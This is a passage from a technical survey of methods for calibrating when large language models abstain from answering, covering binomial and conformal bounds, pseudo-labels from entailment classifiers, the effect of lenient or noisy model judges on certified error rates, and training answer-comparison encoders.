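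One of their examples shows why. Asked who plays Draco Malfoy, Alpaca-7B answered that the actor is Tom Felton. The reference answer was that Thomas Andrew Felton plays Draco Malfoy in the Harry Potter movies. The exact-match rule rejected the model's answer, while an entailment-based rule that also uses machine-made labels accepted it. When nearly every correct answer is counted as an error, no threshold can appear to keep the error rate low.

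The exact-match search still returns the best threshold it found, and that threshold was safe. With the self-consistency score and GPT-3.5, it answered 53% of the questions, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong by the human labels. The supervised entailment search answered 86%, and 22.1% of those answers were wrong. The comparison is rough because the two runs used different amounts of data, but it suggests that exact match lowered coverage by about 33 percentage points.

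Human labels don't always follow the definition, though. Another question is when the Benjamin Button film came out. The reference answer is 25 December 2008, the model answered 2008, and Lee and colleagues list this as correct. By their definition it should count as wrong, because a year doesn't entail a full date. Accepting it is sensible for most purposes, but the guarantee then applies to correctness as the annotators judged it.

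### Why the order of the scores matters

A search that moves up and down like this works best if stricter thresholds always have lower error rates. Lee and colleagues prove in their Lemma 4 that this holds when the score is perfectly calibrated, meaning, for example, that 70% of answers with a score of 0.7 are right. The share of accepted answers that are right then equals their average score. Raising the threshold removes the lowest scores, so the average can't fall.

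The proof holds for any score where a higher value never means a lower chance that the answer is right, even if the score isn't perfectly calibrated.

Repeated errors can violate even this weaker condition. Suppose all ten samples agree on 100 questions, and the model is wrong on 20 of them because it has learned some common misconceptions. On another 100 questions, nine of ten samples agree and the model is wrong on 10. A threshold that accepts both groups has an error rate of 15%, while a stricter one that requires full agreement has an error rate of 20%.

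If the error rate does not fall steadily as thresholds get stricter, the search may move in the wrong direction and miss a threshold that would have passed. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) raise this objection to Geifman and El-Yaniv's search in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*. The correction also becomes harder to justify. When the error rate does fall steadily, a search that has made no mistake so far can follow only one path, and dividing $\delta$ by 12 covers its 12 steps. Otherwise, the labels can lead the search down many different paths, and 12 may be too small. Testing a fixed list of thresholds in a fixed order avoids this problem and does not require the error rate to fall steadily.

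Calibration doesn't guarantee that a low target error rate is achievable. Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a generator that is wrong 10% of the time and assigns every answer the same confidence. If that confidence is 0.9, it is perfectly calibrated, but any threshold accepts either every answer or none, so the system can't reach a 5% error rate without declining every question.

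### Two places where classifier errors enter

The comparison classifier helps produce the score, and it or a similar model may also produce the correctness labels. Mistakes in scoring and mistakes in labeling have very different effects.

Classifier errors in the score reduce the number of questions the system answers, but the bound remains valid because the calibration labels identify which accepted answers are wrong. Suppose that a threshold accepts 400 calibration answers, of which 20 are wrong. The bound is 7.2%, which is within a target of 8%. A worse classifier also merges conflicting samples on 20 other questions that the model got wrong, so those answers now look consistent and the threshold accepts 420 answers, of which 40 are wrong. The observed error rate is 9.5%, so the threshold fails and the developers have to choose a stricter one. False splits make correct answers look inconsistent,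 so the system rejects them. The guarantee would hold even if the classifier answered at random, although the search might well find no threshold that passes.

This guarantee holds only if the system uses the same classifier, prompt and sampling settings after calibration as during it. Developers also can't tune any of these on the calibration set, since trying five classifiers there is much like trying five times as many thresholds. Kotte proves that a system can combine several scores and keep the guarantee if it learns the combination from separate data.

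If the judge mislabels answers, the bound applies to the rate at which the judge marks accepted answers wrong, not to their true error rate. Suppose the judge marks 18 of 300 accepted answers wrong, for a bound of 8.8%, but also marks 9 wrong answers as right. With correct labels, the count would be 27 and the bound 12.2%, so a system with a 10% target would pass when it shouldn't. More calibration data wouldn't fix this, because it would only make the estimate of the judge's rate more precise.

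If the judge misses a share $m$ of the wrong answers that the system accepts, limiting the measured error rate to $\alpha$ guarantees only that the true rate is at most $\alpha/(1-m)$. If it misses a third of them, for example, a 10% limit allows a true error rate of up to 15%. Marking right answers wrong keeps the true rate below the limit and only reduces coverage, as exact match did.

The important figure is the number of errors the judge overlooks among accepted answers. If the comparison classifier is also the judge, this number can be much higher than its overall accuracy suggests, because the score and the labels may miss the same errors. Developers should therefore check the judge on a sample of accepted answers instead of relying on its accuracy over all answers.

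For their main results on open-ended questions, Wang and colleagues count an answer as correct if a sentence encoder gives it a similarity above 0.7 with the reference. If their encoder shares the weakness that Hoche and colleagues found in a different one, a full-sentence answer that names the wrong person could easily count as correct. Their method therefore controls the rate of dissimilar answers on these questions, which could be well below the rate of wrong answers.

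### Conformal abstention

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues' method, conformal abstention, controls a different error rate. It limits the share of all questions that receive a wrong answer, including the questions that the system declines:

$$R = P(\text{the system answers and the answer is wrong})$$

If a system answers 20 of 100 questions and gets 8 of those 20 wrong, $R$ is 8%, which satisfies a 10% limit, but the false discovery rate is 40%. The false discovery rate is $R$ divided by coverage, so it is close to $R$ only when the system answers most questions. A user who sees an answer usually wants to know the false discovery rate.

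The advantage of $R$ is that it never rises when the threshold gets stricter, however good or bad the score is, because declining another question can remove an error but cannot add one. Conformal risk control, a general method for setting thresholds, requires this property. It picks the loosest threshold for which $(\text{accepted errors} + 1)/(n + 1)$ is at most the target, where $n$ is the total number of calibration questions. With 99 questions and a 10% target, it allows up to 9 accepted errors.

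The guarantee is also weaker than the binomial one. It keeps $R$ at or below 10% only on average over all the calibration sets that the developers might have drawn, so the system from one particular set may exceed the limit. A binomial bound with 95% confidence would allow only 4 accepted errors in 99 questions.

To compute the score, the researchers took Gemini Pro's greedy answer, sampled ten more at temperature 0.9, then gave the model the question and asked how many of the ten matched the greedy answer. They tested this on TriviaQA and on Temporal Sequences, which has puzzles about when a person could have gone somewhere and often led to long answers. They used 3,200 calibration puzzles and a 10% error limit. Of the test puzzles, the model declined 12% and answered 8.2% wrongly when the score was based on the expected number of matches. It declined 22%, with a similar error rate, when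 the score was based on the answer's probability. On TriviaQA, where answers were short, the two kinds of score did about equally well.

The paper's most useful idea for judging labels is a calibrated match function. The judge rates the similarity of the answer and the reference, and counts them as a match above a threshold. Any wrong answer is either one that the judge marks wrong or one that it wrongly passes, so

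$$\text{true error rate} \le \text{measured error rate} + \text{rate of wrong answers passed}$$

A stricter match threshold can only reduce the last term. People can therefore check a small set of pairs by hand and use the same conformal rule to calculate an allowance from the number of wrongly passed answers.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues checked 100 pairs from each dataset. On TriviaQA, they counted an answer as right if it contained at least half of the reference's words. This rule made no mistakes, so the allowance for scoring mistakes was about 1 percentage point. The same rule made 13 mistakes on Temporal Sequences, so they switched to Gemini's own similarity rating and chose a threshold that made 4, which gave an allowance of about 5 points. With that allowance, the measured rate of 8.2% means the true rate could be as high as about 13%, above the 10% limit.

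These allowances are averages as well. If a hand check of 100 pairs finds no mistakes, the binomial bound gives an allowance of 3 points with 95% confidence. If it finds 4 mistakes, the allowance is 8.9 points. A check of this size is therefore enough to reveal a bad judge but not to certify a low error rate. For the false discovery rate, the allowance must also be divided by coverage, since all the wrongly passed answers could be among those the system returns. At 50% coverage, an allowance of 5 points becomes 10.

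The method needs one calibration set for the match threshold and another for the abstention threshold. *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (2024) describes how to choose both thresholds using a single calibration set.

### Less cautious rules

High-confidence bounds can reduce coverage considerably, and work from 2025 and 2026 tries to recover some of it. With Alpaca-7B, the self-consistency score and a target error rate of 25%, Lee and colleagues' supervised algorithm was wrong on only 9.8% of the questions it answered, so it could presumably have answered many more.

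*LEC* (2025) rewrites the target so that developers can check it with a simple sum. The false discovery rate is at most $\alpha$ exactly when

$$E[S\,(W - \alpha)] \le 0$$

where $S$ is 1 if the system answers and $W$ is 1 if the answer is wrong. Each accepted wrong answer adds $1-\alpha$ to the sum, and each accepted right answer subtracts $\alpha$. With a 10% target, nine right answers pay for one wrong one. The same constraint can cover a system that passes questions from one model to another.

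Unlike $R$, this sum can rise or fall as the threshold gets stricter, because rejecting a right answer raises it and rejecting a wrong one lowers it. The usual conformal guarantee therefore doesn't apply. Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, require the constraint to hold at every stricter threshold too and add a small safety margin of $(1-\alpha)/(n+1)$. Their guarantee is asymptotic, so it holds in the limit as the calibration set grows but gives no definite bound for a set of a given size.

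The rules differ a lot on small sets. The table assumes one fixed threshold that accepts 100 calibration answers, and a target of 15%.

| Rule | Most errors allowed | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and Dong | 14 | At most 15% wrong, in the limit of a large calibration set |
| Binomial bound | 8 | At most 15% wrong, with 95% confidence |
| Hoeffding's inequality | 2 | The same as the binomial bound |

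In Lin and Dong's tests with a 15% target, accepted answers had average error rates of 14.3% on CoQA and 13.8% on MedMCQA, a set of medical multiple-choice questions. The system answered 46.2% and 58.7% of the questions, about 6 and 7 percentage points more than with Hoeffding's inequality. The binomial bound would have been a fairer comparison, since it probably closes part of that gap while keeping the guarantee. With an average of 14.3%, some individual runs may have exceeded 15%. That may be acceptable for a trivia assistant, but developers who calibrate once before deploying get only one run, and it could be one that exceeds the target.

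### Learning the threshold from user feedback

All these rules assume that future questions resemble the calibration questions. When Kotte applied thresholds set on one dataset to another where the model made more errors than the target allowed, the error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases.

Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, drop the assumption and adjust the threshold while the system is in use. Their algorithm keeps a weight for each threshold on a fixed list. For each question, it draws a threshold at random according to the weights and either answers or abstains. If it answers, the user gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The algorithm lowers the weights of thresholds that led to a wrong answer or an abstention, penalising wrong answers much more heavily. It penalises every abstention because there is no user feedback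 to show whether the withheld answer was right.

A single user reaction provides information about many thresholds. If a user rejects an answer with a score of 0.8, the system would have returned the same answer at any threshold of 0.8 or below, so all of those thresholds should receive the same penalty. If the system abstains, it would also have abstained at every stricter threshold. Using this information makes learning much faster when the list of thresholds is long.

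The guarantee limits the total number of errors over time. After $T$ questions, the system can have given more wrong answers than the target error rate allows, but the excess grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, even if an adversary chooses the questions. The limit on the excess error rate therefore roughly halves each time the number of questions quadruples, if coverage stays about the same. Early users have little protection because the system learns from the wrong answers it gives them.

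The users also judge whether the answers are correct. Someone who asks which mutation a cancer drug targets may well give a thumbs-up to a plausible wrong answer. The algorithm would then keep the rate of thumbs-down below the target, but the error rate could be much higher. The method suits tasks where users soon find out whether an answer was right, such as suggesting commands that they then run.

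### When no useful certificate exists

Some targets are out of reach whatever bound the developers use. If a model is wrong on a share $\mu$ of all questions and the target is $\alpha < \mu$, Kotte shows that the system must abstain on at least

$$\frac{\mu - \alpha}{1 - \alpha}$$

of them. This is the figure for a perfect score, which rejects only wrong answers. With 40 wrong answers in 100 and a 10% target, the system can keep the 60 right answers and between 6 and 7 wrong ones, so it has to decline a third of the questions. Estimating $\mu$ takes one labelled sample and no consistency check at all, so it is worth doing first.

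Real consistency scores do worse because a model can repeat the same wrong answer in every sample. Suppose this happens for 20 of the 40 wrong answers, and all 60 right answers are also the same in every sample. Even the strictest threshold then accepts 80 answers, of which 20 (25%) are wrong. No agreement threshold can meet a 10% error target in this case, however large the calibration set.

Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, using six open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The scores included self-consistency and semantic entropy. At targets below 20%, Kotte could certify 51 combinations with Hoeffding's inequality and 80 with the most efficient of the three bounds. At a very lax target of 40%, 13% of the question-answering combinations passed. The main obstacle was the models' low accuracy. They were wrong on 44% of TriviaQA questions and 80% of questions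 from real Google searches, so a 10% target would require abstaining on at least 38% and 78% of them, respectively. But Kotte counted only exact matches as correct, which must have inflated those error rates. Stronger models and better labels would make more targets achievable.

Mohandas aims for a stricter certificate, for one question at a time. The system samples answers repeatedly, checks each one for validity, and keeps a running upper and lower bound on the probability of an invalid answer. It answers only if the upper bound falls below the limit, and abstains if the question proves infeasible or the sampling budget runs out first. Certifying each question would solve the problem of averages that hide weak subjects, but it takes many samples. Under Mohandas's bound, certifying a 10% limit with 95% confidence takes nearly 300 samples of the same question, all valid. It also requires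 a program that can check whether an answer is valid without a reference, and agreement between samples can't replace that check.

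## Calibrating abstention when most labels come from a classifier

To use the binomial bound, people have to mark accepted calibration answers right or wrong. These labels apply to only one model's answers, so a new model needs new labels. Lee and colleagues had to label thousands of answers by hand for each of their two models. Public datasets hold many more questions with reference answers. For these, all that remains is to judge whether the model's answer agrees with the reference, which an entailment classifier can do almost instantly.

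Some of these pseudo-labels will be wrong, so Lee and colleagues use a smaller set of human labels to correct the error rate estimated from the pseudo-labels.

### Splitting the error rate into three parts

Suppose a selection rule accepts 1,000 answers, and both the classifier and a person label all of them.

| Classifier's label | Really right | Really wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 890 | 30 | 920 |
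| Fail | 20 | 60 | 80 |

The true error rate is 9%, but the rate estimated from the pseudo-labels is 8%. The classifier labeled 80 answers as wrong, but 20 of them were right, and it labeled 30 wrong answers as right.

To write this as a general rule, let $e$ be 1 if an answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $\hat e$ be the classifier's version of the same label. Among accepted answers,

$$P(e=0) = P(e=0,\hat e=1) + P(e=0,\hat e=0)$$

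$$P(\hat e=0) = P(e=1,\hat e=0) + P(e=0,\hat e=0)$$

Both equations contain the wrong answers that fail. Eliminating that term gives Lee and colleagues' identity:

$$P(e=0) = \underbrace{P(e=0,\hat e=1)}_{\text{wrong, passed}} - \underbrace{P(e=1,\hat e=0)}_{\text{right, failed}} + \underbrace{P(\hat e=0)}_{\text{all failed}}$$

In the example, this is 3% − 2% + 8% = 9%. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues' allowance for wrongly passed answers doesn't subtract the 2%, so it would give 11%.

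Developers can measure the share of answers the classifier fails without human labels, on as much data as they have. They need human labels only to estimate the shares it wrongly passes and wrongly fails. The bias in the pseudo-labels depends on the difference between those two shares, so a classifier that wrongly passes 50 answers and wrongly fails another 50 still gives exactly the right error rate.

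### The semi-supervised algorithm

Lee and colleagues turn the identity into an upper bound on the error rate. For each selection threshold they try, the algorithm keeps only the answers that the threshold accepts, some with human labels and most without. It then takes these steps:

1. Choose an allowance $\varepsilon_E$ for wrong answers that pass. Using the human labels, find the loosest entailment threshold at which an upper binomial bound on their share stays within the allowance.
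2. Count the human-labelled right answers that fail at that entailment threshold, and compute a lower bound on their share. The bound has to be a lower one because the identity subtracts this term.
3. Have the classifier label the remaining answers at the same entailment threshold, and compute an upper bound on the share that fail.
4. Combine the results:

$$U_{\text{SSL}} = \varepsilon_E - L_{\text{right, failed}} + U_{\text{all failed}}$$

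Choosing the entailment threshold requires no correction for trying several values, because raising the threshold can only reduce the number of wrong answers that pass.

Each term has its own margin of error, and together they can cancel the benefit of the extra data. Suppose the classifier makes mistakes at the rates in the table above, and the selection threshold accepts 500 human-labelled answers and 5,000 unlabelled ones. Dividing the 5% chance of failure equally among the three bounds gives a combined bound of 5.1% − 0.9% + 8.9% = 13.1%. The 500 human labels alone, with 45 wrong answers, give a bound of 11.4%. If the classifier had made no mistakes on those 500 answers, the combined bound would be 10.7%. Pseudo-labels therefore tighten this bound only if the classifier is very accurate.

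A small allowance requires a high entailment threshold, which lets fewer wrong answers pass but fails more right ones. The algorithm tries five allowances, from the error rate observed among the human labels down to a fifth of that rate, and keeps the one that gives the lowest bound.

It then averages this bound with the ordinary one from the human labels, weighting each by its number of examples. The GPT-3.5 experiment had 10,000 unlabelled answers and about 2,760 labelled ones, so the pseudo-label bound would get roughly 78% of the weight even when it was looser. Both bound the same error rate, so taking the smaller one would be just as valid and never looser than the average.

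The proof has a small gap because it assumes the entailment threshold is fixed in advance, but the algorithm uses the same human labels to choose the threshold and to count the correct answers that fail it. Using separate labels for the two steps would fix this. The human-labelled answers also have to be a random sample. If annotators skip confusing pairs, the classifier will look more accurate than it is.

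### Neutral pairs and shared mistakes

The entailment score measures only the absence of contradiction, so a vague answer can pass. For example, if the reference answer is that Tom Felton plays Draco Malfoy, the reply "a British actor" counts as wrong, but the classifier will probably pass it.

The human labels reveal when the classifier wrongly passes a vague answer, so the bound stays valid. But if many vague answers score close to 1, the algorithm has to set a very high entailment threshold, and correct answers with slightly lower scores will fail. Coverage then falls because the classifier measures something different from what the annotators judged.

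The classifier that supplies most of the labels also computes the self-consistency score, so it can make the same mistake in both. Lee and colleagues' method can handle this because it measures the classifier's mistakes only on accepted answers, where these shared mistakes are concentrated.

### The experiment on GPT-3.5 and Alpaca-7B

Lee and colleagues tested the method on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, with a target error rate of 25% and 98% confidence. The semi-supervised algorithm used 75% of the human calibration labels plus 10,000 unlabelled answers, while the supervised algorithm used all the labels. With GPT-3.5, the semi-supervised algorithm answered 73.3% of questions and the supervised algorithm averaged 75.4%. With Alpaca-7B, the semi-supervised algorithm answered 31.7% and the supervised algorithm averaged 29.6%. They conclude that pseudo-labels can replace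 a quarter of the human labels with little loss in the share of questions answered.

Those supervised figures are averages over two scores, the probability of the answer and the self-consistency score. The semi-supervised algorithm can select either score or use both, so comparing it with these averages favours it. The table compares the semi-supervised algorithm with the supervised algorithm using self-consistency alone, and with two uncertified methods that treat pseudo-labels as human labels.

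| Method | Score | GPT-3.5: coverage | GPT-3.5: error rate | Alpaca-7B: coverage | Alpaca-7B: error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, all labels | Self-consistency | 86.0% | 22.1% | 41.5% | 9.8% |
| Semi-supervised | Chosen by the algorithm | 73.3% | 15.9% | 31.7% | 6.9% |
| Uncertified | Self-consistency | 79.1% | 18.4% | 32.1% | 7.0% |
| Uncertified, filtered | Self-consistency | 81.8% | 20.0% | 33.9% | 7.3% |
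| Uncertified | Answer probability | 41.9% | 9.6% | 9.2% | 2.3% |
| Uncertified, filtered | Answer probability | 17.2% | 2.8% | 3.3% | 0.7% |

With the better score, the supervised algorithm answered a larger share of questions, by about 13 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 10 for Alpaca-7B. It had more human labels, which explains some of the difference, but the result doesn't show that pseudo-labels can replace human labels. Adding unlabelled answers did increase coverage in Lee and colleagues' experiments.

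The uncertified methods did well with self-consistency, but their coverage on GPT-3.5 ranged from 17% to 82% depending on the score and the filter. The filter discards pairs that the classifier is unsure about. This may remove many bad pseudo-labels, but the remaining pairs no longer represent the questions users will ask. With a 15% target on a second dataset, based on SQuAD, the uncertified methods answered only 2% to 13% of questions. At most 0.5% of those answers were wrong, so the classifier had probably marked many right answers as wrong.

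On SQuAD, the semi-supervised algorithm answered 85% of questions when it could choose which score to use. It answered 86% when restricted to the answer's probability, but only 22% when restricted to self-consistency. On Natural Questions with GPT-3.5, it answered 78% when restricted to self-consistency and found no threshold that met the target when restricted to the answer's probability. Letting the algorithm choose avoided the worse score on both datasets and reduced coverage by at most a few points compared with the better one.

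The achieved error rates of 15.9% and 6.9% are well below the 25% target, partly because many bounds have to hold at once. The algorithm divides its 2% chance of failure among three choices of score, 14 search steps, five allowances and several separate bounds. This leaves a permitted chance of failure of about 1 in 84,000 for the bound on the share of wrong answers that pass. For 15 such answers among 500, the upper bound rises from 4.6% at ordinary 95% confidence to 7.6%. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a tighter bound may be necessary, especially for Alpaca-7B. But the supervised algorithm's error rate for that model was also far below the target, so pseudo-labels can't explain the whole gap.

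Both models are long out of date, so the coverage figures themselves say little about current systems.

### Random labelling errors reduce coverage

Two studies from 2026 deliberately corrupted calibration labels. *IntroConformal* (Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas, 2026) studied models that describe images. Its system splits each description into separate claims, asks the same model whether each claim is true, and removes those whose probability of "yes" is below a calibrated threshold. It abstains if no claims are left.

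They calibrated the system for the model LLaVA-1.5 on 400 images, testing each threshold against a 10% limit. With the original labels, it abstained on 25% of test images. Abstention rose to 53.5% when they randomly flipped 5% of the calibration labels, and to 77.1% when they flipped 15%. The error rate, measured against the unflipped labels, fell from 5.4% to under 0.1%.

In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) ran a similar test on models that judge which of two responses is better and abstain when unsure. They tried four judges on three benchmarks with a target false discovery rate of 10%. For Qwen2.5-14B on RewardBench, coverage was 89% with the original labels, 67% when 5% of the labels were flipped, and 20% when 10% were flipped. When 20% were flipped, no judge accepted more than 0.4% of comparisons on any benchmark.

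Random flips make a low error rate look higher because most accepted answers are right, so most flips turn a right label into a wrong one. If the true error rate is $r$ and the share of flipped labels is $\eta$, the measured rate is

$$r_{\text{measured}} = r + \eta(1 - 2r)$$

With 5% of labels flipped, a measured error rate of 10% corresponds to a true error rate of 5.6%. This is close to what Badshah and colleagues found at that noise level, where true error rates were between 4.6% and 5.6%. With 10% flipped, even a set of accepted judgements with no errors has a measured error rate of 10%, so almost no judgements can be accepted under a 10% target.

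The image system kept more of its coverage because its risk measure counts each abstention as zero error and averages over all images, so abstaining more often reduces the effect of flipped labels. The false discovery rate is calculated only over accepted answers, so abstentions add no zeros to offset those labels.

Careless human labels have the same effect. If annotators mislabel 5% of answers at random, calibrating a system to a 5% error target could be nearly impossible, even with an excellent model and consistency score.

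### Why lenient judges are more dangerous

A lenient judge, which marks wrong answers as right, can let an unsafe threshold pass. Suppose the target error rate is 10% and a threshold accepts 1,000 calibration answers, 120 of them wrong. The threshold should fail because its error rate is 12%. If the judge marks 50 of the wrong answers as right, the measured error rate drops to 7% and the threshold passes. If it instead marks 50 right answers as wrong, the measured rate rises to 17% and the threshold still fails.

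| Incorrect labels | Measured error rate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 50 right answers marked wrong | 17.0% | Threshold fails |
| 5% of all labels flipped at random | 15.8% | Threshold fails |
| 50 wrong answers marked right | 7.0% | Threshold passes |

All three sets of labels are 95% accurate. In the lenient case, the 95% upper bound is 8.5%, so the threshold passes comfortably.

A judge understates the error rate if it passes more wrong answers than it fails right ones. When 10% of accepted answers are wrong, right answers outnumber wrong ones nine to one, so the judge understates the error rate only if its miss rate on wrong answers is more than nine times its rejection rate on right ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives an example in which the judge understates the error rate when the true rate is above 25% and overstates it when the true rate is lower.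 Selective generation therefore has some protection against understated error rates, because a good selection rule leaves mostly right answers. But the wrong answers that remain may be the ones that a similar judge is most likely to miss.

Some judges are too lenient for that protection to hold. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested model judges on feedback about 366 incorrect programs written by high-school students. Even the best judges recognised over 96% of valid feedback but under 25% of invalid feedback. If a judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% labelled a set of accepted answers of which 20% were wrong, it would mark only 8.2% of the set as wrong. It would understate any true error rate above about 5%. Assessing feedback on code is probably harder than comparing a short answer with a reference, so these rates may not apply to question answering.

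Judges aren't always lenient. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests whether responses respect human rights, Grok, Gemini and Fanar all missed more violations than they wrongly flagged, while ChatGPT did the reverse. Valjakka and colleagues found GPT-5.4 extremely severe with one prompt and much less so with another. Developers therefore have to measure the direction of the bias for their own judge, prompt and task.

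*UDHRBench* also found that Fanar's safety filter often refused to judge the responses that violated human rights. If developers drop refused cases from a calibration set, they remove a disproportionate share of the errors and understate the error rate, as a lenient judge would. It is safer to count refusals as errors or have a person judge them.

Atabuzzaman and colleagues warn that systematic bias in the labels could lead their method to choose too loose a threshold, but they tested only randomly flipped labels. Their calibration labels came from GPT models. For two of their three tasks, a person checked 372 of these labels and agreed with 86%. The 14% disagreement exceeds the 10% limit, and the agreement rate doesn't show whether the mistakes were mostly too lenient or too strict.

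Test results can hide the same problem. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) calibrates model judges that mark answers to factual questions. In its main experiments, the judges' error rates stayed at or below the target in all 32 combinations of answering model, judge and dataset. Qwen2.5-7B labelled the answers as correct or incorrect by comparing them with references, both for calibration and for testing. The result confirms that the statistical method works, but any consistent mistake by Qwen2.5-7B would be in both sets of labels and wouldn't count as an error. Measuring the true error rate requires human labels, at least in the test set.

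### Correcting a judge with a small human sample

A judge can agree with people on almost every label and still underestimate the error rate. Suppose 90 of 1,000 accepted answers are wrong. A judge that passes 20 of the wrong answers and makes no other mistakes agrees with people 98% of the time, but its labels give an error rate of 7% instead of 9%. A second judge that passes 40 wrong answers and fails 40 right ones agrees only 92% of the time, but its labels give the correct rate because the two kinds of mistake cancel out.

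*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found a related problem when researchers use judge scores to test whether two systems differ. For rating scales, the risk of finding a difference that didn't exist was highest when most agreement measures showed "almost perfect" agreement, and it returned to normal only when agreement exceeded 0.99. For yes-or-no labels, higher agreement reduced the risk but didn't eliminate it.

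One correction uses the judge's two accuracy rates. Let $q_1$ be the share of right answers that the judge passes, $q_0$ the share of wrong answers that it fails, and $p$ the share of all answers that it passes. The true accuracy $\theta$ then satisfies

$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_1 + q_0 - 1}$$

In the example with 1,000 accepted answers at the start of this section, $p$ is 0.92, $q_1$ is 890/910 and $q_0$ is 60/90. The formula gives an accuracy of 91%, which is correct. If the judge passes every answer, the denominator is zero, so no correction is possible.

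$q_0$ is hard to estimate because few accepted answers are wrong. A random sample of 200 accepted answers would contain about 18 wrong ones, and if the judge marked 12 of them as wrong, the 95% interval for $q_0$ would run from 41% to 87%. Even if the other two numbers were known exactly, the corrected error rate could then be from 7% to 15%. Collecting wrong answers from elsewhere would give a more precise estimate, but it might not apply to the wrong answers that the consistency check accepts.

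Prediction-powered inference instead corrects the judge's average directly. It takes the error rate calculated from the judge's labels on a large set without human labels, then adds the average difference, human labels minus judge labels, on a small sample. This is Lee and colleagues' identity, but with one margin of error for the difference instead of separate margins for its two parts.

With 500 human labels, 5,000 pseudo-labels and the mistake rates from the table at the start of this section, a standard large-sample approximation gives a 95% upper limit of 10.8%. The human labels alone give 11.1% by the same method. Adding the 5,000 pseudo-labels therefore tightens the limit about as much as adding 215 human labels would. Even an unlimited supply of pseudo-labels would match only about 320 extra human labels, because the judge's bias must still be estimated from the original 500. Pseudo-labels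 from a more accurate judge would help more.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* reports simulations in which this kind of correction detected real differences more often than the small human sample alone, and nearly as often as human labels for every item would have. Replacing some of the judge's labels with human ones did not remove the bias. Developers using the correction to set an abstention threshold would still have to account for trying several thresholds, and its large-sample approximation gives a weaker guarantee than the binomial bound.

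A single correction for all answers can also fail if the judge is more accurate on some kinds of answers than others. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate and has a version that lets those rates vary between groups of outputs. In a consistency check, one natural way to group answers is by consistency score, because a judge may miss more errors among answers that all the samples repeat. Each group then needs enough human labels of its own.

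Adding more judges helps less when their errors are correlated. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between the errors of Qwen3 judges in the same jury, and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax judges. At a correlation of 0.95, five votes carry about as much information as 1.04 independent ones, so a majority vote mostly repeats the judges' shared mistakes. *Beyond Consensus* found that letting a minority of judges veto an answer reduced leniency more than majority voting did. A regression that estimated each judge's bias from a small human-labelled set did better still. Its estimate of the share of valid outputs was off by at most 1.2 percentage points, about half the error of the best voting method.

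In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li (2026) explains why even poor judges can help once human labels are available. A judge that picks the better of two responses only 30% of the time is as informative as one that does so 70% of the time, because the system can learn to reverse its votes. On RewardBench 2, a calibrated combination of all 174 judges predicted the human-preferred response with about half the loss of a combination of the five most accurate. These experiments used half of each dataset for calibration, which is far more labelling than most developers would want to do. The theory also assumes that judges err independently.

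All these corrections depend on the judge's bias staying the same. If a provider updates the judge model or the developers change its prompt, they can reuse the old human labels, but the updated judge has to label the same answers again so they can estimate its bias. If the answering model changes, its answers need new human labels too.

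## Training the comparison classifier on machine-labelled data

When developers use pseudo-labels to set a threshold, they can measure the labels' bias with a small human-labelled sample and correct for it. Mistakes are harder to correct when the pseudo-labels train a classifier, because the classifier learns them and they affect every later comparison. Training also has a greater possible benefit, because it can teach an entailment model that a short answer and a long one match, which a new threshold can't do.

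Hoche and colleagues tried this in 2026, after their diagnostic tests had shown ready-made classifiers splitting long answers and merging contradictory ones.

### Learning to compare answers from correctness labels

A classifier that judges whether two answers match needs many labelled pairs to learn from. Labelling pairs by hand is slow, so Hoche and colleagues derived them from labels for single answers. They drew ten answers from Llama-3.1-8B to each of 3,160 questions in NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries with short reference answers. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, compared each answer with the reference and marked it right or wrong. Two answers to the same question count as a match if both are right and a mismatch if only one is.

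Only 1,720 questions had at least two right answers and one wrong answer. The other 1,440 were excluded, including every question that the model always got wrong.

The starting point was sentence-t5-large, one of the general-purpose encoders that had done badly in the diagnostic tests. The researchers trained it on three answers at a time, all to the same question: two right ones, $a$ and $p$, and a wrong one, $n$. The encoder reads the question together with each answer and produces a vector $\phi$ of length 1, so the dot product of two vectors is their cosine similarity. The loss for the three answers is

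$$\max(0,\; \phi_a\cdot\phi_n - \phi_a\cdot\phi_p + 0.2)$$

If the two right answers have a similarity of 0.7 and the right and wrong answers have a similarity of 0.6, the loss is 0.1, and training moves the vectors to reduce it. The loss is zero once the first similarity is at least 0.2 higher than the second.

A wrong answer usually has the same topic and much of the same wording as a right answer to the same question, so the encoder can separate them only by the part that differs. To test how much this matters, the researchers retrained the encoder on other kinds of examples and measured how well a score based on the similarities it computed detected wrong answers.

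| Training examples | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| None (original encoder) | 0.679 |
| Pairs of right answers only | 0.650 |
| Right answers, and answers to other questions | 0.705 |
| Right and wrong answers to the same question | 0.759 |

Training on matches alone made the encoder worse, presumably because it learned to call everything similar.

The trained encoder seems to rely on the words that give the answer, even though nothing in its training data marked them. Across 232 of Mistral 7B's correct answers to TriviaQA questions, the token with the most influence on the vector was part of the answer itself 72% of the time, compared with 3.9% for a randomly chosen token.

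### Do all right answers mean the same thing?

The method assumes that all acceptable answers to a question have the same meaning. This is true of "What is the capital of Australia?" but not of "What is a date?", where a fruit and a calendar day are both acceptable. Training on questions like the second teaches the classifier to treat answers with different meanings as equivalent.

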